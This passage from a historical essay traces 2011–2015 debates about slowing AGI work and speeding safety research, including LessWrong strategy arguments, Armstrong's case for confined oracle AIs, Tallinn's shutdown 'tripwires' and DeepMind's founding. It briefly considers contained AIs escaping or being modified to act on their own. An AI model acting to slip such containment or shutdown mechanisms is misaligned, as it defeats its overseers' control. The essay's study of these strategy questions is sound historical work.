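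He therefore concluded that in a modern democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, even a large one, but stopping someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or "a lot of hysteria". The Institute had neither. His description of how society works seems accurate, but it does not justify the arrangement. If the builder is wrong about AGI, people who never agreed to the project suffer for it, so it is not clear why his intuition should count for more than his critic's.

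### Could anyone slow it down?

Bill Hibbard, who had argued in 2003 for regulating AI, agreed in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) that safety research should speed up, and he thought the AGI conferences were useful for that. He was torn about slowing capabilities research. AI could help against poverty, disease and ageing, but it would be a disaster if it came before people had solved its technical and political problems. He decided that nobody could slow capabilities research, because businesses wanted to replace workers, investors wanted an advantage in the market, politicians and armies wanted to process information about people, and medical researchers wanted cures. He therefore thought any effort to slow it would be better put into safety.

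Muehlhauser thought slowing AGI was very difficult but not impossible. One of the two ways he suggested was to have governments treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he recognized that governments that took it that seriously might start an arms race.

His other suggestion was to persuade a few key researchers. He believed that a few people did the most promising work, and that changing their minds might delay the crucial insights by years or decades. Muehlhauser granted that someone else would have discovered general relativity without Einstein, but thought it might have taken a few decades longer. Scientists had changed course before. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience, and Leo Szilard turned from physics to molecular biology when he saw the horror of atomic weapons. Yudkowsky had also reversed his own position.

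Ten years would be enough in the example above, but the historical cases show only that scientists can change their minds, not that this slows the work of others. The Manhattan Project still built its bomb after Rotblat left. Muehlhauser's plan works if only a few people have the crucial ideas, as was perhaps true of general relativity. If progress comes from many well-funded people, as Hibbard believed, someone else soon replaces anyone who leaves. In 2008 Yudkowsky had given a similar reason not to worry about individual builders, which was that the danger came from a crowd who learned from one another.

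Hibbard also thought that the Institute was underestimating how much politics its policy required. Changing the pace of research worldwide would take an intense political effort, and making builders use a safe design once somebody had found one would take another. Hibbard, who had complained in 2003 of the Institute's contempt for ordinary people, still wanted a public movement and thought it might grow out of existing worries about privacy and lost jobs. Muehlhauser doubted that the public could make wise decisions about something so complicated, though he added that experts might do no better.

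The two men also disagreed about how much technical work safety required. As in 2003, Hibbard worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that served its rich and powerful owners. He pointed out that programs based on the language rules linguists had spent generations writing worked poorly, while programs that learned from large amounts of actual speech and writing did better. He expected machines to learn human values similarly, and he argued that an AI with those values would avoid human extinction because every reasonable person abhors it. Muehlhauser agreed that any list of values a person wrote down would be inaccurate, but he objected that a machine might understand what people value without wanting to act on it. He wrote that getting the first superintelligence to want to was like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. If Hibbard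 was right, safety research needed far fewer years than Muehlhauser supposed, and there was less reason to slow capabilities to give it time.

### Telling safety work from capabilities work

The policy assumes that people can tell safety research from capabilities research, but the Institute itself was unsure that they could. *So You Want to Save the World*, Muehlhauser's outline of open research problems, grouped the technical ones under "Safe AI Architectures" and "Safe AI Goals". The first group included how an AI should form beliefs before it has much evidence, how it should reason with limited computing power, and how it could rewrite its own way of making decisions without going wrong. Solving any of these would also help a builder who cared nothing for safety. Muehlhauser admitted that most of this work would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would "in particular" make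 the unfriendly kind easier to build. He still thought somebody had to do it, because without it only unfriendly AI was possible.

Muehlhauser took the overlap seriously enough to write, in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, that the Institute should keep much of its technical agenda secret, for the same reasons that one might hide the DNA sequence of a dangerous virus. Secrecy would limit the leak, but it would also hamper his plan to draw more researchers into safety, since newcomers usually asked first what the technical agenda was. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the list of unanswered questions he posted in the same month as the debates with Wang and Hibbard, includes whether some kinds of AI research reduce risk while others increase it, even though he was asking builders to act on that distinction.

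In the example, safety research has to speed up by a third to finish by the time AGI arrives. Now suppose that half of every gain in the speed of safety research also goes to capabilities. Speeding safety up by a third then speeds capabilities up by a sixth, so AGI arrives in under 26 years while the safety theory still takes 30. Safety research would have to double its pace for both to finish at the same time, in 20 years. If three quarters or more of each gain leaks, AGI comes first however much safety research speeds up, and only the other half of the policy, slowing capabilities, can help.

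Another difficulty is deciding who counts as a safety researcher. Goertzel noticed that Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper referred to "those of us working on AI safety theory" in a way that seemed to leave him out. He said his earlier GOLEM design was more progress towards Friendly AI than anything the Institute had published. Muehlhauser agreed that GOLEM was a safety idea, as was Goertzel's "AI Nanny", and offered to correct the wording. So the Institute accepted that one of the leading builders had also contributed to safety theory. Wang and Goertzel could go further and say that building a childlike AGI was safety research, because nobody could learn how to educate one without having one.

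Goertzel and Pitt had already rejected the idea that the only options were "throttling AGI development" and plunging recklessly ahead. Slowing capabilities work and speeding up safety work also avoids both extremes, so AGI builders and the Institute could agree on that goal and still disagree about which projects served it.

### Studying safety before a design exists

Wang told Muehlhauser that people who did not know how to build an AGI had no chance of knowing how to make it safe. He expected to learn most of what mattered from "baby AGIs", as parents learn from their children. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, had faced the same objection a year earlier from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Tallinn and Karnofsky's exchange (2011), Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it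 began to behave abnormally. Karnofsky thought this was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn accepted the comparison but said he was not treating AGI as an ordinary technological challenge.

Muehlhauser replied to Wang that most of the problems on his list could be studied without knowing how to build an AGI. One was how to extract a coherent set of preferences from humans, which would be useful for almost any final design. This answer is partly convincing, because people can ask what goals a machine should have before they know its design, and the work gives little help to anyone who only wants a powerful AI.

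This work is also very hard to speed up. Muehlhauser told Hibbard that he was "fundamentally, philosophically confused" about what it meant for an AI to learn human values and satisfy them. He did not know whether human values were drives in the brain or what people would want after long reflection, or how to combine the wishes of different people. It seemed to him that researchers would have to solve "huge swaths of philosophy" first, and philosophers had left most of their questions open for 2,500 years. Questions about a particular machine, such as whether it keeps its goals as it learns, are easier to test, but only once somebody has built something like it.

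Suppose that half of the 40 years of safety work can begin now, and the other half has to wait for early systems that, at full speed, would appear in 20 years, ten years before AGI. Slowing capabilities by a quarter throughout would no longer let safety work finish in time. The early systems would arrive after almost 27 years and AGI after 40, leaving just over 13 years for 20 years of work. It would be better to let builders reach the early systems at full speed and then halve the pace. AGI would still arrive after 40 years, but researchers would have the 20 years they need with the early systems. This is close to Goertzel's 2010 plan and faces the same objection, that the early systems might already be too advanced to control.

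## The LessWrong debate over what to do about builders, 2011 to 2012

While Muehlhauser debated AGI researchers in public, LessWrong's members argued among themselves about what they wanted from these researchers. Much of the argument took place under Wei Dai's April 2012 post, *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress*. Dai opened it with a caricature of the typical AI researcher by Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, the researcher finds the danger fascinating, explains that luckily his own work could never produce a superintelligence, and wishes his visitor good luck and more government money.

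Dai thought the phrase "AI risk" was partly to blame. It reminded people of physics accidents and asteroids, so a researcher could feel blameless as long as his work was unlikely to destroy the Earth any time soon. Dai described the problem as how to build, or become, a superintelligence that shares human values. This looked very hard to him, so he considered AI progress bad if it brought the deadline closer without helping to solve the problem.

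This framing let Dai avoid the usual disputes over takeoff. To dismiss the problem, an opponent would have to argue that not even a modest superintelligence was possible, that the future would be close to the best possible if everyone carried on as they were, or that people don't much care about the far future. One reader pointed out that the argument works only on people who are not satisfied with a future that is merely good enough. Someone replied that the argument might suit AI researchers, some of whom were very taken with optimality.

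But Dai's new framing also widened the blame from the small group of AGI builders who had worried Yudkowsky to almost anyone who made computers more capable.

### Dai's five options

When a reader asked what a convinced researcher should do next, Dai listed five options for the community. It could persuade more researchers to lend their credibility to the case against AI progress, talk the most promising ones, especially the young, into other careers, or hire them to work in secret. It could also take the argument to funding agencies and policymakers, or publicise it widely enough to keep talented people from entering the field.

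The objection to recruiting researchers for their credibility was that the community had too little itself. One reader told Dai that his group needed "street cred", because to most people it looked like a modern doomsday cult, and suggested that it start by publishing recognised AI work. Dai answered that this would help its reputation but would also directly promote AI progress. For that reason he had turned down offers to co-author academic papers on his decision theory, although he would have liked to see his ideas in print. He preferred to bring better arguments to the few mainstream researchers who already took the Institute seriously and ask them to vouch for it.

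Another reader thought it incredibly unlikely that the best person to consult about a real danger would be a popular blogger with no earlier achievements. That is a sensible way for a stranger to decide whom to listen to, but it does not show whether the blogger's argument is sound. The Institute could not easily dismiss such complaints. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised it at length, and Muehlhauser replied that the complaints were generally either correct or not yet answered by the Institute in clear writing.

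Critics called the proposal to steer people into other careers hypocritical, since the Institute was telling others to stop so that it could build the machine itself. One reader joked that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence should be called the Singularity Institute *against* Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky had been open about the plan. In a video posted in 2011, he explained that there would be a friendly AI only if somebody built one, and concluded, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A commenter quotes the video under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

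The charge did not fit Dai, who had never belonged to the project and had argued against it since 2004, when he suggested that the Institute would do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI. But a researcher hearing the request to stop would hardly distinguish between Dai and the Institute. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai later argues that the Institute's plan made it very difficult for anyone calling for a pause to attract attention or money. He adds that a small team could never have been confident enough in its design to justify switching it on, so the plan was either pointless, because the team would have refused to do so, or reckless, because it would have gone ahead without good reason.

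Carl Shulman had offered a partial defence in 2011, saying that one of the main purposes of assembling a small team was to have people who could actually stop and abandon a design they could not show to be safe. This answered the complaint that the Institute would be as reckless as anyone else, but outsiders had to trust the team's restraint without any way to check it. In the 2025 discussion, a commenter who had spent years around the Institute's researchers credited them with doing roughly what Shulman had predicted, saying that they did a period of confidential research, concluded that it would not work, and changed course.

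Readers thought the idea of hiring researchers to work in secret sounded like a film villain's plan. One thought secret progress was the worst kind, because nobody outside would catch the mistakes and the result would shock most people. Another asked how anyone could tell whether a small hidden group would do better than the world's scientists and armies. Dai explained that he had a narrower group in mind, very promising researchers who might accept the argument but be unable to bear giving up their life's work. The community could pay them to continue, keep their results out of public view, and have them on hand for contingency plans.

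This was more sensible than it first sounded, since it would have slowed the spread of ideas without asking anyone to give up a career. But the Institute would have had to match the salaries of the best people in the field, and those people would have had to accept that their colleagues would never read their work. The Institute would also have had to be good at keeping secrets and at judging when to use what it had learned.

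Dai's plan to approach funders and policymakers ran into a problem, because AI had no clear boundary. A reader asked him whether statistics, machine learning, theoretical work, self-driving cars or speech recognition counted as AI progress. The reader wanted a Schelling point, a line that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. Dai admitted that there didn't seem to be one. His argument applied even to computer hardware, so anybody he singled out could point to other fields that were just as dangerous and ask why he was picking on them. A reader replied that people sometimes have to choose an arbitrary point and defend it to avoid a slippery slope.

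An individual can live with a vague boundary because he only has to decide about his own work. A funding agency has to write down which applications it will reject, and a legislature has to tell courts what it has forbidden. Dai hoped only to slow AI progress somewhat and did not expect to stop it. An arbitrary rule might be good enough for that, if it covered work that mattered and researchers could not easily escape it by renaming their projects.

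Readers were also unsure what publicity would do. In a discussion two months later, someone suggested going directly to the public. Another asked whether hostile public opinion would do much more than drive research underground or make researchers more guarded, and a third remarked that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already tried hard to frighten people. A workshop had also raised the possibility of converting environmentalists to the cause. In the discussion under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, Armstrong expected this to be difficult and thought small, tightly focused pressure groups would do much better. He thought any publicity that made the subject look more like one for cranks would be bad.

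The reader who had started the discussion was still not satisfied. He had asked how to leave researchers a "line of retreat", but Dai had listed things that other people could do to them. It seemed to him that substantially more younger researchers now took the arguments seriously, but that they could act on them only by spreading them or changing careers. He thought the AI community would have to change its view of what counted as important work, and that this would happen gradually if individuals could express their new beliefs through research that used their existing skills and didn't ruin their careers. Dai replied that he himself had completely missed the point, and that the problem was hard and worth thinking about, but he had no solution.

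I think this was the most useful objection in the thread, because all the others become easier to answer once somebody has met it.

Researchers who can move into respectable safety work do not have to choose between their conscience and their salary, and they can vouch for the argument without looking as if they have joined a cult.

### Scientists who changed course

Muehlhauser discussed how to persuade researchers in *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* (June 2012), part of a series on how donations could reduce the danger from AI. The Institute was studying scientists who had stopped researching a topic after realising it might be dangerous, or who had moved into advocacy or ethics out of concern about their own work. Muehlhauser hoped to learn what made them act.

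His first example was Rotblat, whose departure from the Manhattan Project he also mentioned to Hibbard. The second was Michael Michaud, who had resigned from SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, partly because he worried about the safety of trying to contact aliens. The third was Paul Berg, who had joined biologists' voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing together of genetic material from different organisms, when nobody yet knew how dangerous it was.

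Berg's case is the most encouraging precedent. Rotblat and Michaud left while others continued the work, but Berg and his colleagues held back together, so none of them fell behind the others by being careful. The biologists could do this because they already knew and respected one another. A moratorium among AGI builders would have needed the same trust, but in 2012 the people proposing restraint were mostly outsiders.

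The study, at least as Muehlhauser described it, also had a design weakness. Looking only at scientists who changed course can't show which influences made the difference, because many others may have read the same warnings, had the same doubts and carried on. Researchers would need to compare Rotblat with the physicists who stayed at Los Alamos.

In the meantime, Muehlhauser proposed talking to AGI researchers and giving them introductory papers. He wanted to focus on people who were both highly competent and doing work that mattered for AGI. He named Josh Tenenbaum, who builds computer models of human learning; Henry Markram, a neuroscientist trying to simulate the brain; and Shane Legg. Legg was an odd choice for an effort to raise awareness, because he had already accepted the danger in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky and disputed only the Institute's strategy.

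One reader strongly supported the proposal because he thought Google was much more likely than the Institute to develop powerful AI. Another warned that it could do more harm than any of the Institute's other projects. If the Institute's people looked like cranks without realising it, this reader argued, competent researchers would come to associate safety with crankery. The reader added that talking about advanced concepts one barely understands impresses people who understand them even less, but puts off experts.

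His example was Yudkowsky's argument that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some world, is the simplest theory and therefore the most credible. The reader objected that a theory must also predict what a particular observer sees, and that many-worlds needs extra machinery to pick out that observer, which Yudkowsky hadn't counted toward the theory's complexity. Others disputed this, and one thought the issue too subtle to condemn a whole organisation. But the reader's point about persuasion doesn't depend on who was right about the physics. He said that even an AI researcher who already believed in the danger would dismiss the Institute if it argued its case so carelessly.

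The best practical suggestion was that the Institute stop trying to spread awareness broadly. Instead, it should talk to the few AI researchers most sympathetic to its position, learn from them where it was wrong, and ask them how to persuade the rest. The critic of the physics argument called this biased because the Institute would be collecting opinions from people who already agreed with it. He was right that sympathetic researchers are poor judges of whether the Institute's case is true, but they may still know which parts of it their colleagues will find ridiculous.

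By October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser was contacting technical people who might want to attend a workshop and running small pilot projects to find out which kinds of outreach worked.

### What a convinced researcher is worth

How much effort such outreach deserved depended on the value of convincing one researcher. In 2011, some participants in a "Rationality Minicamp" spent an evening trying to calculate this, and one published the result as *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*. They assumed that a single researcher, picked at random from the whole field, would have the key insight behind the first AGI, and that humanity would survive if and only if that person took safety seriously. They put the risk from AI at 10 per cent, and guessed that a hundred good papers in the right journals, at $100,000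 each, would convince 30 per cent of researchers.

On these figures, $10 million cuts the risk of extinction by three percentage points, or three billionths per dollar. The writer calculated that this saves a little over two lives per dollar, counting only the seven billion people then alive, but the correct product is 21. The writer was suspicious of even the lower figure, but could not find any omission large enough to make the papers a bad investment. According to another participant's comment, one reader suggested that the true benefit might be a hundred times smaller, which would still mean about one life saved for every five dollars, using the corrected figure.

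Yudkowsky objected to the assumption that winning builders over would be enough. He wrote that a researcher does not gain the power to build a friendly AI by becoming concerned about it, and that concern is easy, because "you just put on a look of grave concern". The researcher would have to solve much harder problems, perhaps with completely different technology, and might not be good enough to do so. He thought the best one could hope for from most builders was that they would retire. The next builder in line would then destroy the world instead, unless the people working on a friendly AI finished first, a process he had earlier compared to dealing through a deck of cards. If persuasion were enough, he said, he would put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia.

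Suppose that ten teams are equally likely to build the first AGI and that each has a 10 per cent chance of making it safe, so the overall chance of a safe outcome is 10 per cent. If outreach persuades three teams and raises their chance of making it safe to 50 per cent, the overall chance rises to 22 per cent. The three persuaded teams have a 30 per cent chance of building AGI first, which contributes 15 percentage points, and the other seven teams contribute 7.

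If the three persuaded teams quit instead, one of the remaining seven builds the AGI later, and the overall chance falls back to 10 per cent. If each team has the same constant chance of building AGI each year, and the ten together would have taken 20 years on average, the seven will take between 28 and 29. To match the result of the three teams staying in the race and working more safely, somebody has to use those extra eight or nine years to raise the other seven teams' chance from 10 to 22 per cent.

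The delay grows much faster as more teams leave. If nine of the ten quit, the last one would take 200 years on average. This is why a commenter who had attended the minicamp wrote that halting risky projects brings only a modest delay unless almost all researchers are affected. The example also favors the case for quitting, because it assumes that nobody replaces the teams that leave. If three new teams replace three that quit, there is no delay.

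The same commenter thought the minicamp model also overstated the careful teams' chances of winning. It picks the winner at random from all researchers, but commercial or military competition may reward those who skimp on safety. Suppose that working safely makes each of the three persuaded teams in the example half as likely to finish first as any other team. They then win about 18 per cent of the time instead of 30, and the overall chance falls from 22 per cent to about 17, which is still well above 10.

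The commenter also argued that if a few simple precautions were enough to make an AI safe, any group sophisticated enough to build one would probably take them once it saw that it was making real progress, making outreach unnecessary. If safety is hard, concern is not enough. Outreach helps most when the precautions work but builders would not have found or adopted them unaided. On Yudkowsky's view, the 10 per cent and the 50 per cent should both be close to zero, because nobody had a theory that would let even a worried team succeed.

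Several readers thought he had overlooked what persuaded researchers could do besides building AGI or quitting. One pointed out that universities employed far more clever people than the Institute ever would and already paid them to study whatever they found interesting, so any who became convinced that the problem mattered would work on it. The writer of the post agreed. He said that taking safety seriously would mean more than spending a few extra days on safety features before switching the machine on, and might involve handing the whole project over to friendliness experts. Those experts had to exist first, and he thought academia could help to produce them.

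This reply seems stronger than Yudkowsky allowed. If the three teams that quit take up safety research, they slow the race and also speed up the work that must be finished before the race ends, as differential technological development recommends. The hundred papers would also have begun to provide the respectable career that Dai's reader had asked for. The writer admitted that such papers would be hard to get into the leading computer science journals, whose editors considered philosophy and futurism outside their subjects.

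In 2011 Dai proposed investing in cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people of exceptional intelligence, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they were old enough to do safety research. His acquaintance Justin Shovelain circulated a document that also argued for enhancing human intelligence first, and told Dai that most of the two dozen people who read it agreed or nearly agreed. Dai never learned why the idea went no further, but he suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about building a friendly AI directly was part of the reason. Yudkowsky had written, however, that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if a better technique turned up.

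Dai's plan needs a longer delay than a few resignations can provide. In the example, a child born when three teams quit would be about 28 when one of the others finished, which leaves only a few years for research. The technology to produce such children would also have to mature first. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who took the other side in the 2025 discussion, also doubted that the new geniuses would help. He argued that existing geniuses mostly did not work on safety and had done more to advance the dangerous kind of AI, so he expected more of them to speed up everything and bring the same bad outcome sooner. He complained that Dai had listed the faults of the Institute's plan without comparing it with an alternative, when its defenders had always said it was very bad but the others were worse.

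### Steering builders towards oracles

In March 2012, in his answers to Muehlhauser's list of strategic questions, Armstrong recommended working with companies to make their systems safer and offering them useful tools, "not solely nagging them all the time". He thought the Institute was unlikely to finish its theory of friendly AI in time, and he expected attempts to stop others from building dangerous AI to fail. He said the community should give away any information that increased safety, because "beggars can't be choosers", and could change its approach later, when it had more influence.

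His main hope was the oracle, an AI that its makers confine and use only to answer questions. He wanted to make sure that if other people built AGIs, the first ones would be oracles, though he did not advocate building one. He saw no drawback to pushing a dangerous project in that direction.

Dai thought it was a short step from an oracle to an unfriendly AI but a long way to a friendly one, because people would still have to work out what its values should be. In his view, it hardly mattered whether the first AGIs were oracles if unfriendly ones followed immediately. He expected that once knowledge of how to build oracles spread, somebody would fail to contain one properly or would deliberately modify one to act on its own initiative.

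Armstrong answered that oracles, unlike other kinds of AGI, would let people realise that superintelligence was possible while they were still alive to do something about it, and they might then take safety seriously. They could also run experiments, whereas the Institute's approach required getting the theory right with no chance to test it. He thought this opportunity would be most useful in a takeoff of medium speed. A fast takeoff would be over too soon, and in a slow one people would move on from oracles before AI became intelligent enough to be dangerous.

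Dai acknowledged that he might be underestimating how long the knowledge would take to spread, especially if the first project was military, but noted that armies and their contractors did not seem better than anyone else at protecting their networks. He preferred that safety researchers decide which experiments they needed and build limited programs for those. He thought a machine that could answer almost any question was unnecessarily dangerous for this purpose.

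Some readers of Dai's own post made the case for harmless tools in a different form. One argued that solving engineering problems, wanting to act in the world, and having morals were separate things, and that a machine could be superb at the first without having the second. Such tools might even protect people from a botched attempt at a moral machine. Another reader replied that the tool and its user should be treated as a single system. If the user's intelligence limits what the system can do, the system will be weaker than the same tool used by a superhuman intelligence. If it doesn't, the tool is effectively making the decisions, and people still have to solve the problem of getting it to do what they want.

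That reply is a serious objection to relying on oracles in the long run, because the pressure to remove the human bottleneck grows with the tool's ability. It is weaker against Armstrong's proposal, which was to use oracles only for a temporary stage while people studied the machines and prepared. His case depends on how long that stage would last, which neither he nor Dai could estimate.

They also disagreed about how the advice would affect builders. Dai wrote that steering builders towards oracles would have a drawback if the right thing to do was to push them not to build an AGI at all. Another reader thought that guidelines for oracles might weaken the case against building AGI in general, and Armstrong conceded that this was possible. But he said that in his experience, getting AGI people even to admit that there might be safety issues was "over 90% of the battle". He was helping to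 organise a conference with some of them at the time and expected to learn more about how they reacted.

The reader was not persuaded and replied that noticing safety issues, then dismissing them by following some guidelines, might be worse than not noticing them.

Suppose that, among the ten teams, Armstrong's guidelines raise each team's chance of a safe result from 10 to 15 per cent, so the overall chance is also 15 per cent. If nobody would have listened to a more demanding message, the guidelines are a clear gain. If three teams would otherwise have made deeper changes and reached 50 per cent, but now feel that they have done enough, the guidelines have cut the overall chance from 22 to 15 per cent. The best case is that those three make the deeper changes and the other seven follow the guidelines, which gives 25.5 per cent. Armstrong's policy is therefore a good one unless it makes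 builders complacent. People could have investigated whether it does at the time by questioning builders before and after they received the advice.

The community already knew that Goertzel had admitted the danger by 2002 and was still building his AI ten years later. His admission had left anyone who wanted him to stop far from succeeding.

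## DeepMind and the builder who accepted the danger, 2009 to 2015

Shane Legg had also accepted the danger and kept building, but unlike Goertzel he found enough money. DeepMind, which he co-founded in London in 2010, became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. It is the clearest case of how a builder who believes the warnings acts, and of how much his belief affects the company once someone else owns it.

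### From Webmind to DeepMind

Legg, a New Zealander who trained in mathematics, began as a software engineer, mostly for American companies that specialised in AI, according to Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2009), a notice for one of his talks. Goertzel was his boss at Webmind. During those years Legg read Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. TIME reported in 2023 that he had never changed his mind about the date and had taken it seriously enough to return to university in 2003.

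Legg's doctoral supervisor in Switzerland was Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, the idealised reasoner that Wang later refused to call intelligent. Legg defended his thesis in June 2008 (USI notice, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008). In the thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), he studied how agents like AIXI behave in unknown environments and what limits real computers face in imitating them. He ended by discussing what superintelligence would mean for the world. The Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. Three months after the defence, he told Yudkowsky in a comment thread that the Institute's strategy was unlikely to work.

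Legg set out his alternative on his blog in August 2009. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, that the Institute was "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and so would almost certainly fail. Under his venture-capital plan for AGI, the parent organisation would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one of its teams began to make serious progress, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. This works only if somebody notices the progress in time and the parent organisation still controls the team at that point.

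On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a two-hour talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg described MC-AIXI, a version of Hutter's model cut down to run on real computers, which had learned noughts and crosses and a simple form of Pac-Man without being given any strategy. He expected many groups to be working on brain-like AGI by the early 2020s, and some of them to get time on the largest supercomputers. He thought an almost human-level program might then become superintelligent quite suddenly, and predicted nobody would have a practical theory of Friendly AI by then.

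Wood described two possible responses. One was to move researchers from other kinds of AGI into Friendly AI, which he thought would be very hard because people were working independently all over the world. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he called reckless. Legg chose to build AGI himself and try to make it safe.

He met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had run a video-game studio before taking a doctorate in neuroscience. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), which summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, they met at a lecture on AI safety. This may not have been the Halloween talk. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, an activist and childhood friend of Hassabis.

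Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that Hassabis thought a single leading project offered the best chance of safe AI, and imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre. This was close to the Institute's plan, though Hassabis did not intend to wait for a finished theory. Legg had joined a single project, although he had earlier wanted to back many.

### What Legg believed while he was building

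In 2011 a LessWrong member who was emailing experts about AI risk sent Legg questions. Legg gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

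Several of his other answers help to explain why he kept going despite those odds. He thought the people who understood a human-level AI would probably scale it up far beyond human ability, and that it would begin improving itself only afterwards. If so, the builders would have some control during the most important stage, and it would matter a great deal who they were. He did not know how fast self-improvement would be. It might be very fast, or it might be impossible because extra computing power brought so little extra intelligence.

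As in 2008, Legg thought safety research needed a design to work on. He called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", since nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work. One reader objected that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to build it, because researchers could study a family of designs, check that it was safe and only then explore within it. This is a good reply if theory can settle which families are safe, but Legg thought abstract analysis could settle only some questions.

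Legg wanted much more money spent on reducing the risk but thought the main obstacle was cultural, because the subject would stay on the fringe until researchers took human-level AI seriously. He warned that once they did, large companies or governments might start to panic in secret and begin an arms race. Someone who fears this has a reason to work on safety quietly inside a company instead of campaigning.

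Legg suggested that one sign human-level AI was less than five years away would be a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and carry its understanding from one game to another. In December 2013 DeepMind showed a program that had learned to play Atari games from screen images. It did not meet his test because it learned each game separately, but the company was working towards what its co-founder regarded as a warning sign.

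### The Summit and Peter Thiel's money

DeepMind met its first large investor through the Institute. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported Yudkowsky's work and was willing to fund unlikely ventures. In Mallaby's account, as retold in *Book Review*, an essay on the biography he wrote, Legg took Hassabis to the Institute's Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both founders to Thiel.

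According to the journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote the Sam Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. She gives this account in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Alton says only, in *The end is nigh*, that Yudkowsky "played a role" in the introduction to Thiel. Hassabis has told interviewers that he caught Thiel's interest at a party by talking about chess.

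In an interview summarised in Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), Mallaby also credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, with championing the investment when most people considered AI a dead end, and says Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets. These accounts are compatible, since one person can make an introduction and another can argue for the investment, but they differ over whose part mattered most. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where he works, so his book may lean towards the founders' view. Hagey's subject is Thiel's relationship with Yudkowsky, which puts Yudkowsky nearer the centre.

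In all of these versions, Yudkowsky helped a builder whose strategy he had rejected two years earlier. The introduction gave him no say in what the company did next. Thiel did not invest mainly for safety either. According to Mallaby, Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in it, and by late 2012 he would not invest more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

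### Jaan Tallinn's two bets

Tallinn supported the Institute and invested in DeepMind. He had come across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" in 2007, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, and later wrote to offer his help. Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* reports that he was a sceptic until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009.

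Tallinn has said that he took no part in DeepMind's first round of investment, although people have sometimes described him and Thiel as its original funders. He said his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He also served as a director, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn*.

The reasons Tallinn gave Karnofsky in May 2011 could support both commitments. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits" and compared himself to a patient looking for a cure. Such a patient would want several teams trying different methods, and Tallinn said the world needed many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not". He knew of two to five. He also expected the insights that might make the Institute's work irrelevant to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. DeepMind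 was an AGI start-up run by a neuroscientist, and one of its founders already worried about extinction.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined that conversation and raised an objection that also applies to the investment. Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that people might understand the bomb so poorly that the actions they associated with defusing it were "the ones most likely to set off the bomb". Funding a careful builder is a good example, because the builder will spend most of the money on making AI more capable.

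A careful investor can reply that he is only taking the place of a careless one, who would have supplied the same money without asking for precautions. That argument is strong when a company has plenty of willing investors. DeepMind, however, had trouble raising money, and Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for more, so Tallinn's fund probably added to what the company could do. In return, Tallinn got a seat from which he could raise concerns, but with 1 per cent of the shares he had to rely on persuasion.

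### What the founders asked of Google

By 2013 DeepMind could not raise enough money to pay the high salaries it needed to keep its researchers. Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, boasted about DeepMind to Larry Page, one of Google's founders, which helped bring Google in as a buyer. Musk also tried to buy the company himself. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $500 million, according to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, published the following week.

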